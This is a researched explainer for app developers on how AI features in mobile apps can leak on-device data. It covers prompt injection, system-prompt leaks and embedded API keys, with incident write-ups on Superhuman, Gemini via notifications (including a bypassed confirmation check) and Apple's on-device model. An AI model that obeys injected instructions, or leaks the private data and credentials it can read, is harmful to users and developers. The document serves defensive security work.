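# Theft of data stored on a phone through AI features in mobile apps

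## How an AI feature in an app reaches data on the phone

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Many mobile apps now contain an AI feature, which sends text to such a model and then shows the reply or acts on it. For example, a travel app may use one to plan a route, and an email app may use one to summarise messages. The feature is more useful when it can draw on data the app already keeps on the phone, but anyone who can manipulate the model may then be able to extract that data.

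The prompt is all the text that the model receives for one reply, and the user writes only a small part of it. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a training session for app developers, breaks down the prompt of a fictional social network for tea drinkers. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's one-sentence request, then extra context that the app supplies: past orders, saved recipes, upcoming calendar events and posts by friends.

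Much of that context comes from the app's local store, meaning its databases, settings files, caches and anywhere else it keeps data on the phone. The operating system protects the local store with a sandbox, which separates apps from one another. Android gives each app its own user ID and process, as Google's *Application Sandbox* explains, and the core of the operating system blocks one app from reading another's data. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* describes an equivalent for iPhones, where each app has its own home directory and can reach other information only through services the system provides.

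None of this stops an AI feature from reading the app's data, because the feature is part of the app. An attacker who cannot open the app's files may still be able to get text into the model's input, and the app, which is allowed to read its own files, then reads them for the attacker. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without access tricks it into using its own legitimate access for them.

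A hypothetical health diary app stores 5,000 entries on the phone, 200 of which the owner has marked as private. It also stores a login token, the string of characters that the app sends to its server in place of a password. The app's AI feature answers questions about the diary, such as when the headaches began, and summarises documents that the owner imports, such as a letter from a clinic.

### Four paths from the local store to the model

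A language model cannot open a file, so code in the app has to fetch the data and place it in the prompt. Developers can arrange this in four ways. Security depends on whether the developer selects the data in advance or the model selects it when the user asks a question.

The simplest method is to copy data straight into the prompt. The diary's developer might include the last thirty entries every time, whatever the user asks. Anyone reading the code can tell exactly what the model will receive, but this method also makes it easy to share too much. A developer who wants the model to find one phone number may include the whole address book. Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks*, a guide for Android developers, warns against this and recommends a narrow function that finds a single contact by name.

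A search over stored text is more selective. The app keeps an index of its contents, looks up the passages that best match the question and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Apple built it into iOS 27. With Apple's *SpotlightSearchTool*, a developer can let a model search the app's own index, the files and directories that the app created, or both. Apple's example is a note-taking app whose user wants last Tuesday's meeting notes, and its sample code caps the results at 20. The wording of the query determines what the model receives. A question about sleep brings in the diary entries that mention sleep, including private ones unless the developer has kept them out of the index.

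The third path is a tool call. A tool is a function in the app that the model can ask to have run, and Apple's *Tool*, the reference page for developers, sets out the sequence:

1. The framework puts the tool's name, description and parameters into the prompt.
2. The model, in place of an answer, outputs a request for the tool with the parameters filled in.
3. The app's own code runs and fetches the data.
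4. The framework returns the output to the model as further text, and the model either answers or requests another tool.

Apple's sample tool fetches contacts, and the model chooses how many, from one to ten. The developer sets the range and the model picks a value inside it. (Apple packages its search as a tool as well, so an app can easily use both arrangements at once.)

Lastly, the app can let the model write a database query. The app gives the model a description of its tables, then runs whatever query the model writes. This method can answer questions that no developer foresaw, such as how many entries since March mention both migraine and bad sleep. It also gives the model the most freedom, since a query can access any table that the app's database connection can open. In the diary, that could include all 200 private entries, as well as the login token if the developer keeps it in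 the same database.

The model that receives the data may run on the phone or on a server. Hau, Hassan and Zhou, in *LLMs in Mobile Apps*, examined the code of 149 open-source Android apps that use language models and found that 132 of them called a model vendor's service over the internet. Most of the 149 were small projects, 101 of them with a single contributor, so the proportion among large commercial apps may well differ. Apple's *Foundation Models* framework now lets an app use the same code to reach the model on the phone, larger models on Apple's servers and other companies' models, and a single conversation can move between them. In a crafts app shown in Apple's *What’s new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), a model on the phone analyses the user's photos, and then a server model takes over with the full context of the analysis. An app built this way could fetch a diary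 entry for the phone's model and send it to a server a question or two later.

Running the model on the phone keeps data away from whoever operates the server, and Google's *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* recommends it for highly sensitive data for that reason. It does not protect against an attacker who manipulates the model. Wherever the model runs, its output can include anything the app gives it, including login tokens and keys. Google also states that nobody can trick a model into leaking a file that the app never let it read.

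### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and theft

Models give data away because they follow instructions from almost any source. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that the developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a document all end up in one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and that the model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. A sentence in an imported letter can therefore work as a command. It will not work every time, since the same input can produce different replies, but an attacker can usually try again. Any text that an attacker wrote to steer the model is hostile text, however it arrives.

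People often confuse two terms for these attacks, "jailbreak" and "prompt injection". A jailbreak is input written to make a model ignore its instructions or safety training. (Phone owners also use the word for removing the phone's own protections, for which "rooting" is the unambiguous term.) Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it into the feature and indirect if it is hidden in content the feature reads, such as a web page, a calendar invitation or the letter from the clinic. The terms overlap because a typed jailbreak that extracts someone else's data is also a direct prompt injection.

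Willison, who coined "prompt injection", would limit the term to cases where trusted and untrusted text share a prompt. He objects that developers who treat it as another word for jailbreaking conclude that the worst outcome is an embarrassing reply, consider that the model vendor's problem, and stop worrying about it. Apple's session makes a similar distinction, covering outsiders who attack the app and leaving out people who try to get around a model's guardrails.

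Data is stolen only if it belongs to someone other than the person who gets it. If the diary's owner jailbreaks the AI feature and gets it to print all 200 private entries, they haven't stolen anything, because they wrote the entries and could already read them in the app.

The attacker may be holding the phone. Suppose someone borrows an unlocked phone and finds that the diary app requires a fingerprint to open a private entry. They can ask the app's AI feature about the entry instead, and the feature may have no such check. On a family tablet, several people may use the app under one account, so the feature cannot tell a parent's question from a teenager's. In other cases, the user is allowed to have the phone but is not entitled to all the data on it. For example, a company's sales app may store customer records that an employee needs one at a time but should not copy in bulk.

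The developer can be a victim too. Many developers put their own secrets into the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the top of the prompt, because they assume users will never read it, but users do. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the entire system prompt of My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat's phone app, leaked this way in 2023. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that over 80% of the apps tested on several commercial platforms leaked their system prompt. Usually only the wording of the instructions is exposed, but 1.6% of the leaks contained access secrets such as API keys, which work like passwords that let one program use another's service. One popular travel-planning app had the key for a mapping service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could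 copy the key and run up usage. About 52% of the developers whose apps leaked had included an instruction to keep the prompt confidential. This figure doesn't show how many leaks such instructions prevent, but developers clearly cannot rely on them to keep a key secret.

The remaining attacker is a third party who never touches the phone but sends the owner something that the AI feature will read. The owner, acting in good faith, then asks for a summary. In Apple's tea app, the untrusted sources are the calendar and the friends' feed, because anyone can send an invitation and a "friend" can post anything. In the health diary, the untrusted source is the imported document, whose writer could place instructions in the same prompt as the owner's medical history.

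### The three conditions

Theft through an AI feature requires three conditions at once: the model reads hostile text, it can access private data, and there is a channel through which data it has read can reach the attacker. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025, and Apple now teaches it to app developers, crediting him. Apple broadens the third condition to include any action with a side effect, such as deleting photos or spending money. That is sensible for apps that can do those things, but Willison's original wording fits theft better because deleting a photo does not send it to anyone.

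A January 2026 case in Willison's collection, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, has all three parts. Superhuman, an email program, had an AI feature that summarised recent mail. Hostile text got in through an attacker's email, which was among the messages the feature read. The feature could also read the rest of the inbox, which held financial, legal and medical messages. Data could get out because the program would load images from a Google web address that could also record any text in the request. After the user asked for a summary, the contents of dozens of emails went to the attacker. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

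The theft fails if any one of these conditions is removed. According to Willison, vendors usually fixed the products on his list by blocking the route through which data could leave. Teaching the model to ignore hostile text has not worked reliably so far. Apple describes the problem as an open area of research, and Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. He considers that rate a failing grade in web security, where attackers keep trying until something gets through.

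Someone who borrows the phone can ask the diary for its private entries and read or photograph the reply on the screen, so they need no hidden channel to the internet. The developer can't keep the borrower's text out either, because the feature is designed to take typed questions. The diary's developer can work on all three conditions to stop a stranger who plants instructions in a document, but against a borrower they can only limit what the feature can read for the person asking.

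### Where the evidence comes from

Few studies attack the databases of mobile apps directly. In *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era*, a survey of how researchers examine phone apps, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the known threats largely to work on language-model applications outside phones. They consider systematic methods for checking AI features in apps immature. They also expect the risks to be worse on phones, where health records, financial credentials and location history sit together on one device. This expectation is reasonable, but they infer it from what phones contain and do not measure what attackers have taken.

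Public incident reports also mostly concern products other than phone apps. Willison's 2025 essay lists 17 cases in which researchers had shown this kind of theft against real products, but he identifies only one of them, Anthropic's Claude app for iOS, as a phone app. His collection, which runs to July 2026, consists almost entirely of web services and desktop programs. Google's guide for Android developers, *Mitigate AI risks in your app*, lists prompt injection first but gives no figures on how often it succeeds.

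Most of the research that does involve phones is about agents that operate the phone for the user by reading the screen, tapping, typing and switching between apps. *Not an A11y* (2026) and *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026) are recent examples of this research. These agents work across apps from the outside, whereas the diary's feature runs inside one app and reads the data that app has stored.

A model may follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read. This weakness comes from the way models process a prompt, and there is no reason to think phone apps are exempt. Attack success rates, however, depend on the model, the tools the developer has exposed to it and the routes by which a particular app can send data out. A percentage measured on a desktop email program or a screen-reading assistant is therefore at best a rough guide to what would happen to the health diary.

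## What apps store on the phone and who can read it

To limit what an AI feature can read, a developer first needs a list of what the app has stored. The main database is easy to remember because someone designed it, but developers can easily miss the copies of its data that the operating system or a code library makes automatically, such as network caches, logs and backups.

### Listing what an app has stored

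OWASP's *MASTG-TEST-0207*, part of a public guide to testing mobile apps, gives a method for Android that works whatever code wrote the files:

1. Copy the app's private folder to a computer.
2. Use every part of the app, enter sensitive data wherever it accepts any, and note what was entered.
3. Copy the folder again and compare the two copies to find new and changed files.
4. Decode or decompress anything in a disguised format, then search for the noted data and for keys and passwords.

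OWASP's *MASTG-DEMO-0010* shows how to find the files that a small sample app writes. One script records the time before the tester opens the app, and a second lists every file created or changed after that time. The list has one file, which contains a password in plain text.

The search is most reliable if the tester first adds a fake record with a unique value, such as the name of a medicine that doesn't exist, because any match must then be a copy of that record. If the app has an AI feature, the tester should also ask it about the record, since this may create more copies. The tester can then delete the record in the app and search again to find any copies that remain.

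Developers can browse their own app's files with the Device File Explorer in Android Studio, Google's programming tool. A tester examining another developer's app usually needs a rooted phone. samsclass.info's *My H-E-B iOS App Caches Passwords Insecurely* describes such a test on a rooted iPhone. The tester triggered the function that stores data, opened the app's data folder and searched it for the text entered. The app, from an American grocery chain, had stored the user's password. Testers without a rooted iPhone can often extract an app's files from a backup on a computer.

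### The ordinary stores and what ends up in them

Most apps keep structured data, such as messages or diary entries, in SQLite, a small database that runs inside the app. GitHub's *Cleartext storage of sensitive information using a local database on Android* warns that SQLite stores everything as unencrypted, readable text by default. Core Data, Apple's framework for storing app data, does not encrypt by default either, according to Y-Security's *0x06d Testing Data Storage*.

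SQLite often records changes in a second file next to the database, called a write-ahead log, before merging them into the main file. A tester who publishes as 0x1ris points out that this log can hold recent rows and deleted ones. Someone who copies only the main file may therefore miss the newest entries, and an entry the owner recently deleted may still be readable in the log.

Settings files are readable text on both systems and hold small values, such as the time of a daily reminder. Developers save login details there too, probably because saving a value takes only a line or two of code. Y-Security's *0x05d Testing Data Storage* shows an Android settings file containing a user name and password.

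Web caches are harder for developers to notice. On iPhones, Apple's standard networking code saves traffic in an unencrypted database called Cache.db unless the developer turns this off. *Looting iOS App's Cache.db*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, reports that this file contained session cookies or login tokens more than 90% of the time, and fairly often the user's full password. These figures come from the firm's experience with clients' apps, not a random sample, but the mechanism would affect any app that uses the default. A developer can put the login token in protected storage and still leave a second copy in the cache.

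Android apps also write diagnostic messages to a log that the whole system shares. Since Android 4.1, only privileged system apps can get permission to read it, but Android Developers' *Log Info Disclosure* warns that the apps manufacturers preload on their phones sometimes have that permission. *Is Your Private Information Logged?* (2026), a study of Android app logs, reproduces a log line in which an app recorded a user's name. The likely accident with an AI feature is worse, because a developer who logs each prompt while fixing a bug and forgets to remove that code will log any diary entries the prompt contains.

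Backups copy most of these stores at once. Android Developers' *Back up user data with Auto Backup* explains that Android's automatic backup is on by default and uploads almost all of an app's files to the user's Google Drive, up to 25 MB per app. By comparison, 5,000 diary entries of 1,000 characters each take up only about 5 MB. Android leaves out cache folders and a special no-backup folder, and developers can exclude other files. It encrypts the backup end to end only on Android 9 or later, and only if the user has set a screen lock. On Android 12 and later, if the developer writes exclusion rules for cloud backup but none for direct transfer to a new phone, the transfer still includes everything outside the cache and no-backup folders.

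TrustedSec considers a backup the most likely way for an attacker to get an iPhone app's files, either through the owner's iCloud account or from a computer that holds a copy. *iOS Pentesting*, a tester's handbook by chinnidiwakar, says that iOS excludes the cache folder from backups, but TrustedSec's tester frequently retrieves Cache.db from them. A developer can check whether a particular app's cache is included by making a backup and looking for it there.

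Some files sit outside the app's private folder. Android has shared storage for photos, documents and exports that other apps may need. According to Android Developers, other apps can read these files with the user's permission or through the system's file picker, and the files remain after the user uninstalls the app that saved them. If the diary exports a PDF of headache dates for a doctor, that PDF is readable text in a place the diary no longer controls. On iPhones, a company's apps can share a folder called an App Group container, so a poorly secured app can expose data that a better secured one put there. AppSec Labs' checklist tells testers to check these containers and the pictures that iOS takes of an app when it goes into the background, which could show an open diary entry.

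Apps can avoid storing sensitive data as readable text by using the iOS Keychain, which stores small secrets such as tokens, or the Android Keystore, which holds keys that an app can use to encrypt its data. TrustedSec recommends them for tokens, passwords and the key to an encrypted database, but its testers very rarely find that a developer has encrypted the database.

### Why the phone is a weak place to keep data

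The phone's sandbox protects an app's files from other apps, but people lose phones, root them and copy their contents to laptops. On a rooted phone, any program may be able to read the files. MITRE ATT&CK's *Stored Application Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists spyware called SpyDealer that took data from more than 40 apps, including WhatsApp and Skype. Android 9 added a rule that blocks apps from reading each other's internal folders, so newer phones are better protected against this kind of theft.

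The developer will normally never find out if someone reads a database stored on a phone, even if that person reads 5,000 entries. A company that keeps the records on a server can log every query and notice when one account downloads that many.

Old data also accumulates. Someone who began the health diary in 2019 may still have every entry on the phone, and an AI feature added in last week's update can read them all. The owner wrote those entries before any such feature existed and may never have considered that a model would process them.

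The sandbox does nothing to restrict code inside the app, so an advertising library can read the same files as the AI feature.

### What an AI feature adds

AI features store new kinds of data on the phone. A chat history records the questions and replies. Some features also save short facts about the user for later conversations, such as "takes medication for migraine". A search index holds copies of stored passages, or numbers computed from them. Apps normally keep all of these in ordinary databases and files, so any text in them is readable by default.

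The copies can lose the protection the originals had. Suppose the diary's owner asks the AI feature about a private entry. The feature quotes the entry in its reply, and the app saves the reply in the chat history without marking it as private. A later search of old chats may then show the quote without a fingerprint check. Deleting the original entry leaves the copies in place unless the app also removes them from the chat history and the index. The file of remembered facts is smaller but perhaps more tempting to a thief, who could learn more from thirty lines of it than from an hour of reading diary entries.

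Theft of stored data is most serious for apps that people use mainly for conversation. *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026), by the mobile security company Oversecured, describes flaws in several AI companion and chatbot apps on Google Play. One companion app had a screen that any other app on the phone could open and load with its own web code. Because that code ran inside the companion app, a malicious app could have used it to read the user's conversations or insert fake messages, even with the sandbox working properly.

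Oversecured also found a chatbot app that contained a key for OpenAI's service and another for the developer's Google Cloud account. The second key gave access to a project for invoices and billing. It might also have exposed users' conversations if the developer kept them in the same project, but Oversecured doesn't report finding any. Oversecured sells scanning for such flaws and doesn't say how many apps it checked. It withheld the names of the flawed apps because the developers had not fixed the problems. Its findings are good evidence that these mistakes happen in real apps, but they can't show how common the mistakes are.

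### Keys and system prompts inside the app

Two academic studies give figures for keys. Developers should keep the key for a model vendor's service on their own server. The app sends the user's question to that server, which adds the key and forwards the request. If the developer puts the key in the app instead, everyone who installs the app receives a copy.

In *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) ran an automated tool on 2,950 Android apps and gained unrestricted use of the language model in 120 of them. In 65 cases the tool used credentials written into the app's code, and in 13 more it picked up a key while the app was running. The true number of vulnerable apps is probably higher, because the tool often failed to find the screen where users talk to the model. When the researchers navigated to that screen by hand for 40 apps, the tool succeeded in 18 more.

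Many of the developers were following bad instructions. All 22 apps that used a keyboard toolkit called Tappa had the key in their code, and the toolkit's sample code put it there. After the researchers contacted the developers, those of 16 apps improved their security. Other developers did not reply or considered the problem minor, and one got in touch only after an attack had cost them money.

*Poster: Your Key is Mine* (Gao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined 500 iPhone apps whose App Store listings suggested that they used a language model. Six students tried the apps on their own phones while a proxy, a program that sits between the phone and the internet, recorded the traffic. The paper confirmed that 203 of the apps called a model and reports that 52 of those (25.6%) leaked a key, or about 10% of all 500 apps.

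The 25.6% may combine two faults. Gao and colleagues divide the 52 apps into 18 that called a vendor directly with an embedded key and 34 that offered the model without authentication. It isn't clear whether those 34 also exposed a vendor's key. If they didn't, the rate for embedded keys is 18 out of 203, or about 9%. Most of the affected apps were obscure, with a median of 30 user ratings. The students saw the keys in network traffic, so some apps may have fetched the key from a server instead of storing it on the phone.

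A stolen model key mainly costs the developer money. Both papers cite the security company Sysdig's estimate that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. The user's data is at risk when the key also opens other services, as Oversecured feared for the cloud account.

Keeping the system prompt on a server makes it less likely to leak, but does not reliably keep it secret. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 181 Android apps by hand and got past at least one restriction, such as a limit on free questions, in 127 of them. They recovered the system prompt in 22 of 24 cases where the app itself added it. When a server added it, they still recovered it in 34 of 58 cases by asking the model.

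### Conversations that outlast the delete button

Running the model on the phone avoids the need for a vendor's key, but it can leave traces of the conversation in the phone's working memory. In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* (2026), Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues describe ORISA, a tool they built for police investigators. In their hypothetical scenario, a suspect plans a crime with a chat app that works entirely offline, then deletes the conversation, and the police seize the phone while the app is still running. Iris, one of the apps they studied, saved no chats to disk, so a search of its files would not have recovered any.

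When the user deleted a conversation, the apps stopped keeping track of the memory that held it but did not erase that memory. The text was still there as a list of tokens and as the key-value cache, a large set of numbers that a model computes from the conversation so far to avoid processing it all again for each new word.

The researchers tested 10 Android apps with three models. They set each model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, to 256 or 512 tokens, which made 60 combinations. In each, they typed invented project notes until the conversation overflowed the window, then deleted the conversation and copied the app's memory. ORISA recovered everything still in the window at deletion and about a third of what had dropped out of it. The researchers then loaded the recovered state into a model on a computer, gave it a larger window and asked it to list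 the notes.

The paper's headline result is that these moved sessions revealed 169.6% of the knowledge in the original. The average session received 94 facts, of which 27 were still inside the window when the researchers deleted the conversation. After the move, the model listed 46, about half of all the facts the user had typed. The percentage compares the 46 with the 27, averaged over the sessions.

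Xu and colleagues also tested whether a moved session behaves like the original. Over 450 questions, the two gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers. Both made up answers to 26 of the 150 questions about information they had not been given, so an investigator would still have to check the model's answers.

ORISA needs a copy of a running app's memory, which the researchers took from a rooted phone. Someone who borrows the phone for five minutes couldn't do this, though a police laboratory might. If the health diary ran its model on the phone, any entry the AI feature had fetched could remain in memory after the owner deleted the chat. The developer would have to overwrite that memory and also delete the chat from the database.

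### An inventory for the health diary

The table below lists what the developer of the hypothetical health diary might find after searching the app's files. An item counts as needed only if the AI feature must have it to answer questions about the diary or summarise an imported letter. The app's code can access almost everything listed, but the feature needs less than half of it, and usually only part of each item.

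| Item | Where it is | Sensitivity | Does the AI feature need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 ordinary entries | Main database, readable text | High: medical history | Yes, the entries relevant to the question |
| 200 private entries | Same database | Very high | Not by default |
| Recently deleted entries | Write-ahead log | High: the owner believes they are gone | No |
| Login token | Settings file, with a copy in the web cache | Very high: opens the account | No |
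| Reminder times | Settings file | Low | No |
| Imported letters | App's private folder | High, and outsiders wrote them | Yes, the one the owner asks about |
| Chat history | Main database | High: quotes diary entries | Yes, the current conversation |
| Remembered facts | Main database | High: a summary of the owner's health | Yes, those relevant to the question |
| Search index | Separate index files | High: copies of entries | Yes, with private entries left out |
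| System prompt | App's code | Low, if it contains no secrets | Yes |
| Model-service key | App's code; belongs on the developer's server | Very high for the developer | No, the server can add it |
| Debugging log | Android's system log | High if it includes prompts | No |
| Exported PDF reports | Shared storage | High: other apps may read them | No |
| Nightly backup | Owner's Google Drive | Very high: includes most of the above | No |
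| Text left by a model on the phone | Working memory | High: includes fetched entries | Only during the conversation |

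## How an attacker's text reaches the AI feature

Once the developer knows what the AI feature could give away, they need to find out who else can put text into its prompt. Apple teaches developers to list every source of data that feeds the prompt, then mark as untrusted any source that takes input from outside. The list has to include the output of tools, which enters the prompt after the user asks the question. Google treats web data, shared files and other users' content as untrusted.

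Sources also differ in who can write to them and whether the phone's owner would notice. An attacker who needs only the owner's phone number has a much easier job than one who has to hold the phone. The table shows both differences for the health diary, assuming a later version also reads web pages, notifications and photos.

| Route | Who can write to it | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|
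| Chat box | The owner, a borrower, and the author of any text the owner pastes in | Not what a borrower types, and perhaps not a sentence inside a long pasted text |
| Imported documents | Whoever wrote the file or changed it on the way | Not if the text is invisible or deep in a long letter |
| Web pages | The site's operator, and anyone who can post on the site | Rarely |
| Messages and notifications | Anyone who can contact the owner through an app on the phone | The owner may see the alert without reading the message |
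| Images | Anyone who sends a picture, or who wrote on something the owner photographs | Not if the writing is tiny or faint |
| Records in the app's database | Anyone whose text the app saved earlier | Rarely, since the text may have arrived months ago |

The developer can't treat everything in the chat box as the diary owner's own words, because the owner may paste in text that someone else wrote. If the owner copies a forum post about a migraine drug into the chat and asks whether it is accurate, a stranger has written most of the prompt.

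Imported documents can contain text that people cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. Code that extracts text from a file normally ignores its colour, so the phone's owner can read a letter from a clinic before importing it and still miss text that the model receives.

Images are a newer route. Android apps can give the phone's built-in model a picture along with text (InfoQ, *Android GenAI Prompt API Enables Natural Language Requests with Gemini Nano*, 2025), and apps can do the same in the test versions of iOS 27 (Crosley, *Apple Foundation Models*). A photo of a letter can contain the same instructions as the letter itself. If the diary checks imported text for suspicious instructions, it will miss any in a picture unless it converts the picture to text first.

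A record in the app's own database can also contain an attacker's words. In Apple's example, hostile text makes the model create a kitchen timer whose label is another instruction. When the user later asks which timers are running, that label enters a new prompt. Developers should trust a record no more than they trust the person who wrote its text, even if the app has stored it for years.

### Hostile text on web pages

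*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed prompt injections on 11,722 public web pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of prompt injection, added matches from two search engines that index internet servers, and checked 31,206 candidates. Site operators had placed 78% of the injections. Another 20% were in material that sites host for others, such as job adverts, and only 1.4% came from commenters and other ordinary users.

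The researchers found only 236 of them in plain view. Over 13,400 were invisible to human readers, most of them in parts of a page that browsers never display. The rest had disappeared or were on pages that would not load by the time the researchers looked.

Few of the people who wrote these instructions wanted private data. Many wanted to spoil the output of programs that copy websites, forbid the reuse of their work or expose automated job applicants. Only 13 injections were meant to extract information, nine of them the system prompt and four of them secrets. The search covered only public pages and known phrasings, so the true number is higher. An attacker who wanted to steal data from the users of one app would also have little reason to leave the text where a web crawler could find it.

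Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when given either the page's code or a snapshot that kept its structure. Structure seems to help because it shows the model that a passage was hidden or was not part of the article. A fifth of the runs with page code failed outright, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so that result is less reassuring than it looks. The snapshots had the same 1.1% rate with far fewer failures.

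Phone app developers have a strong incentive to choose plain text. According to Crosley, Apple's on-device model can handle only about 4,000 tokens for the prompt and reply combined, and the code of an ordinary web page can easily exceed that. Before extracting the text, an app could still remove whatever a browser would not display, which would eliminate most of the injections in this study.

In six runs, models warned that the page contained a malicious instruction and then followed it. A warning in the reply therefore does not prove that the attack failed.

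### Notifications that steered Gemini

Anyone who can message a phone's owner can make text appear on the phone. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (June 2026) describes how Or Yair, a researcher at the security company, used this to attack Google's assistant, Gemini. On Android, a Gemini component called Utilities can read notifications and reply to them. According to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*, Utilities works with Gemini automatically, although some functions need extra permissions.

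An attacker could send the text in a message through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, SMS or any other app that shows notifications, without installing anything on the victim's phone. This was enough as long as the victim then asked Gemini to check their notifications. SafeBreach had carried out similar attacks through calendar invitations, and after Google added defences against those, Yair used notifications instead.

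The simplest effect was to change what Gemini told the user. In one demonstration, Gemini announced a fake WhatsApp message in which the user's manager asked the user to put research documents in a Google Drive folder. The attacker didn't need to know a name, because Gemini could attribute the message to a real sender from the user's other notifications. People tend to have Gemini announce messages while driving, when they can't check the screen. If the user complied, the documents would reach the attacker without Gemini sending anything.

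Yair also bypassed a check meant to confirm that the user had agreed to sensitive actions. Gemini then opened a connected window, and the same method could control a boiler and lights. It could also open web pages, which reveals the phone's approximate location and can start downloads. In another demonstration, Gemini put the phone into a Zoom call and streamed its video, but this relied on a test phone Yair had set up to redirect one web address to a local server.

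Two effects lasted beyond the conversation. Gemini stored a false name for the user in its long-term memory and scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a message to the phone could also affect Gemini on a tablet or smart speaker.

The daily task comes closest to the theft of stored data. SafeBreach showed that Gemini would read the messages on schedule, but not that the messages would reach an attacker. SafeBreach also published no success rates, so its demonstrations show that these attacks were possible but not how often they would have worked.

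SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a program that screens text for attacks, had stopped the methods in the report. According to The Hacker News, there is no evidence that anyone used the methods against real victims. Google made the change on its servers, so users didn't need to install an update. Users can stop Gemini from accessing notifications by disconnecting Utilities or withdrawing the permission on the phone.

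The diary app's developer can't fix Gemini but does control what the app puts in its notifications. If a reminder quotes yesterday's entry, an assistant that reads notifications will receive that entry alongside messages from strangers.

### Attacks on models that run on the device

Unlike Gemini, which relies on Google's servers, the small language model that Apple builds into recent iPhones and Macs runs entirely on the device. Other developers' apps can also use it. RSAC, the company behind a large annual security conference, tested how well this model resists attack in *Rotten Apples*, published in April 2026. The paper assumes that an app uses the model to process emails, web pages or PDFs, and that an attacker wrote part of that material. Apps can reach the model only through the operating system, which, as far as RSAC could tell, screens both the input and the output for unsafe content.

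For each trial, the researchers randomly chose an ordinary task (such as changing a text to American spelling), a paragraph from Wikipedia, and an offensive sentence. They put hostile text inside the paragraph and checked whether the model produced the offensive sentence instead of doing the task. It did in 76 of 100 trials.

The trials produced unwanted text and involved no private data. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* suggests that an attacker might also have been able to get health data from SmartGym, a fitness app, or family videos from VLLO, a video editor. RSAC inferred this from what those apps can access and doesn't report an attack on either. However, its head of research, Petros Efstathopoulos, said in The Register's *Security researchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing at users* (2026) that the team had confirmed one real action, adding a new entry to the user's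 contacts.

RSAC acknowledges that whether the inference holds for a particular app depends on what its developer has connected to the model. An app that uses the model only to correct spelling exposes little beyond the text being corrected, but the health diary could expose a great deal. Apple's filters might not help much, because RSAC describes them as looking for unsafe content such as profanity, and a diary entry about migraines contains none.

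RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were using vulnerable apps. Some coverage exaggerated the scale, such as The Register's report that up to 1 million apps used Apple's AI. RSAC's own figure is only a rough guess, because RSAC counted App Store reviews of apps that Apple highlighted in September 2025 and assumed that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one, a tenfold range.

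On 15 October 2025, RSAC told Apple about the attack. Apple added protections against this particular attack in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026. RSAC has seen no sign that attackers used the technique. Efstathopoulos expects models to get better at recognising prompt injection but still calls it "a cat and mouse problem".

A test by the browser company Brave came closer to exposing stored secrets. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from June 2026, describes an attack on Cotypist, a Mac program that suggests the user's next words in any application, using a model that runs entirely on the computer. Brave put instructions in a local document, and Cotypist followed them. It suggested "BANANA" when the user typed about the weather in London, and it also suggested the user's stored credentials.

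Cotypist inserts a suggestion only if the user presses the Tab key, so Brave considers the possible damage limited. Even then, the password only goes into whatever the user is writing, and the attacker would get it only by receiving that text, for example in a reply to an email. Brave reported the problem on 1 June, and Cotypist's developers confirmed it the next day. Brave doesn't say how many attempts the attack took. Cotypist is a desktop program, and the nearest equivalent on a phone would be an AI keyboard, which also handles text for many apps.

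### Is a model on the phone safer than one in the cloud?

A local model does have a privacy advantage. With Gemini Nano, the model built into many Android phones, the input and output never leave the device (InfoQ, 2025). A diary entry that stays on the phone can't leak from the model vendor's records. Google lists vendors' insecure storage of prompts as one way private data leaks. A break-in at a vendor could also expose many people's entries at once, whereas a stolen phone exposes one person's.

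Careful engineering on the server reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger models, to give users nearly the same privacy as processing on the phone. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher describes finding a path traversal flaw in it, a type of bug that lets an outsider make a program access files it shouldn't. Apple paid a $150,000 reward for the finding. Flaws in such a server don't affect apps that never contact it.

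The privacy advantage applies only while the data stays on the phone, and small models' limits on input length may push developers towards a server. The Android feature that InfoQ describes can summarise documents of up to 3,000 English words. According to Crosley, Apple's server model accepts up to 32,000 tokens, eight times as many as the model on the phone. If the diary's owner imports a forty-page hospital record, the app has to process it in pieces or send it to a server.

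Running the model on the phone does not separate instructions from data. Brave argues that developers should ask whether trusted instructions and outsiders' text share a prompt, rather than whether a feature uses the cloud. The RSAC and Cotypist cases support this, since both models ran locally and still followed instructions in material they were only supposed to process. The app around a local model can usually still connect to the internet, so data may leave the phone even though the model sends nothing to a vendor.

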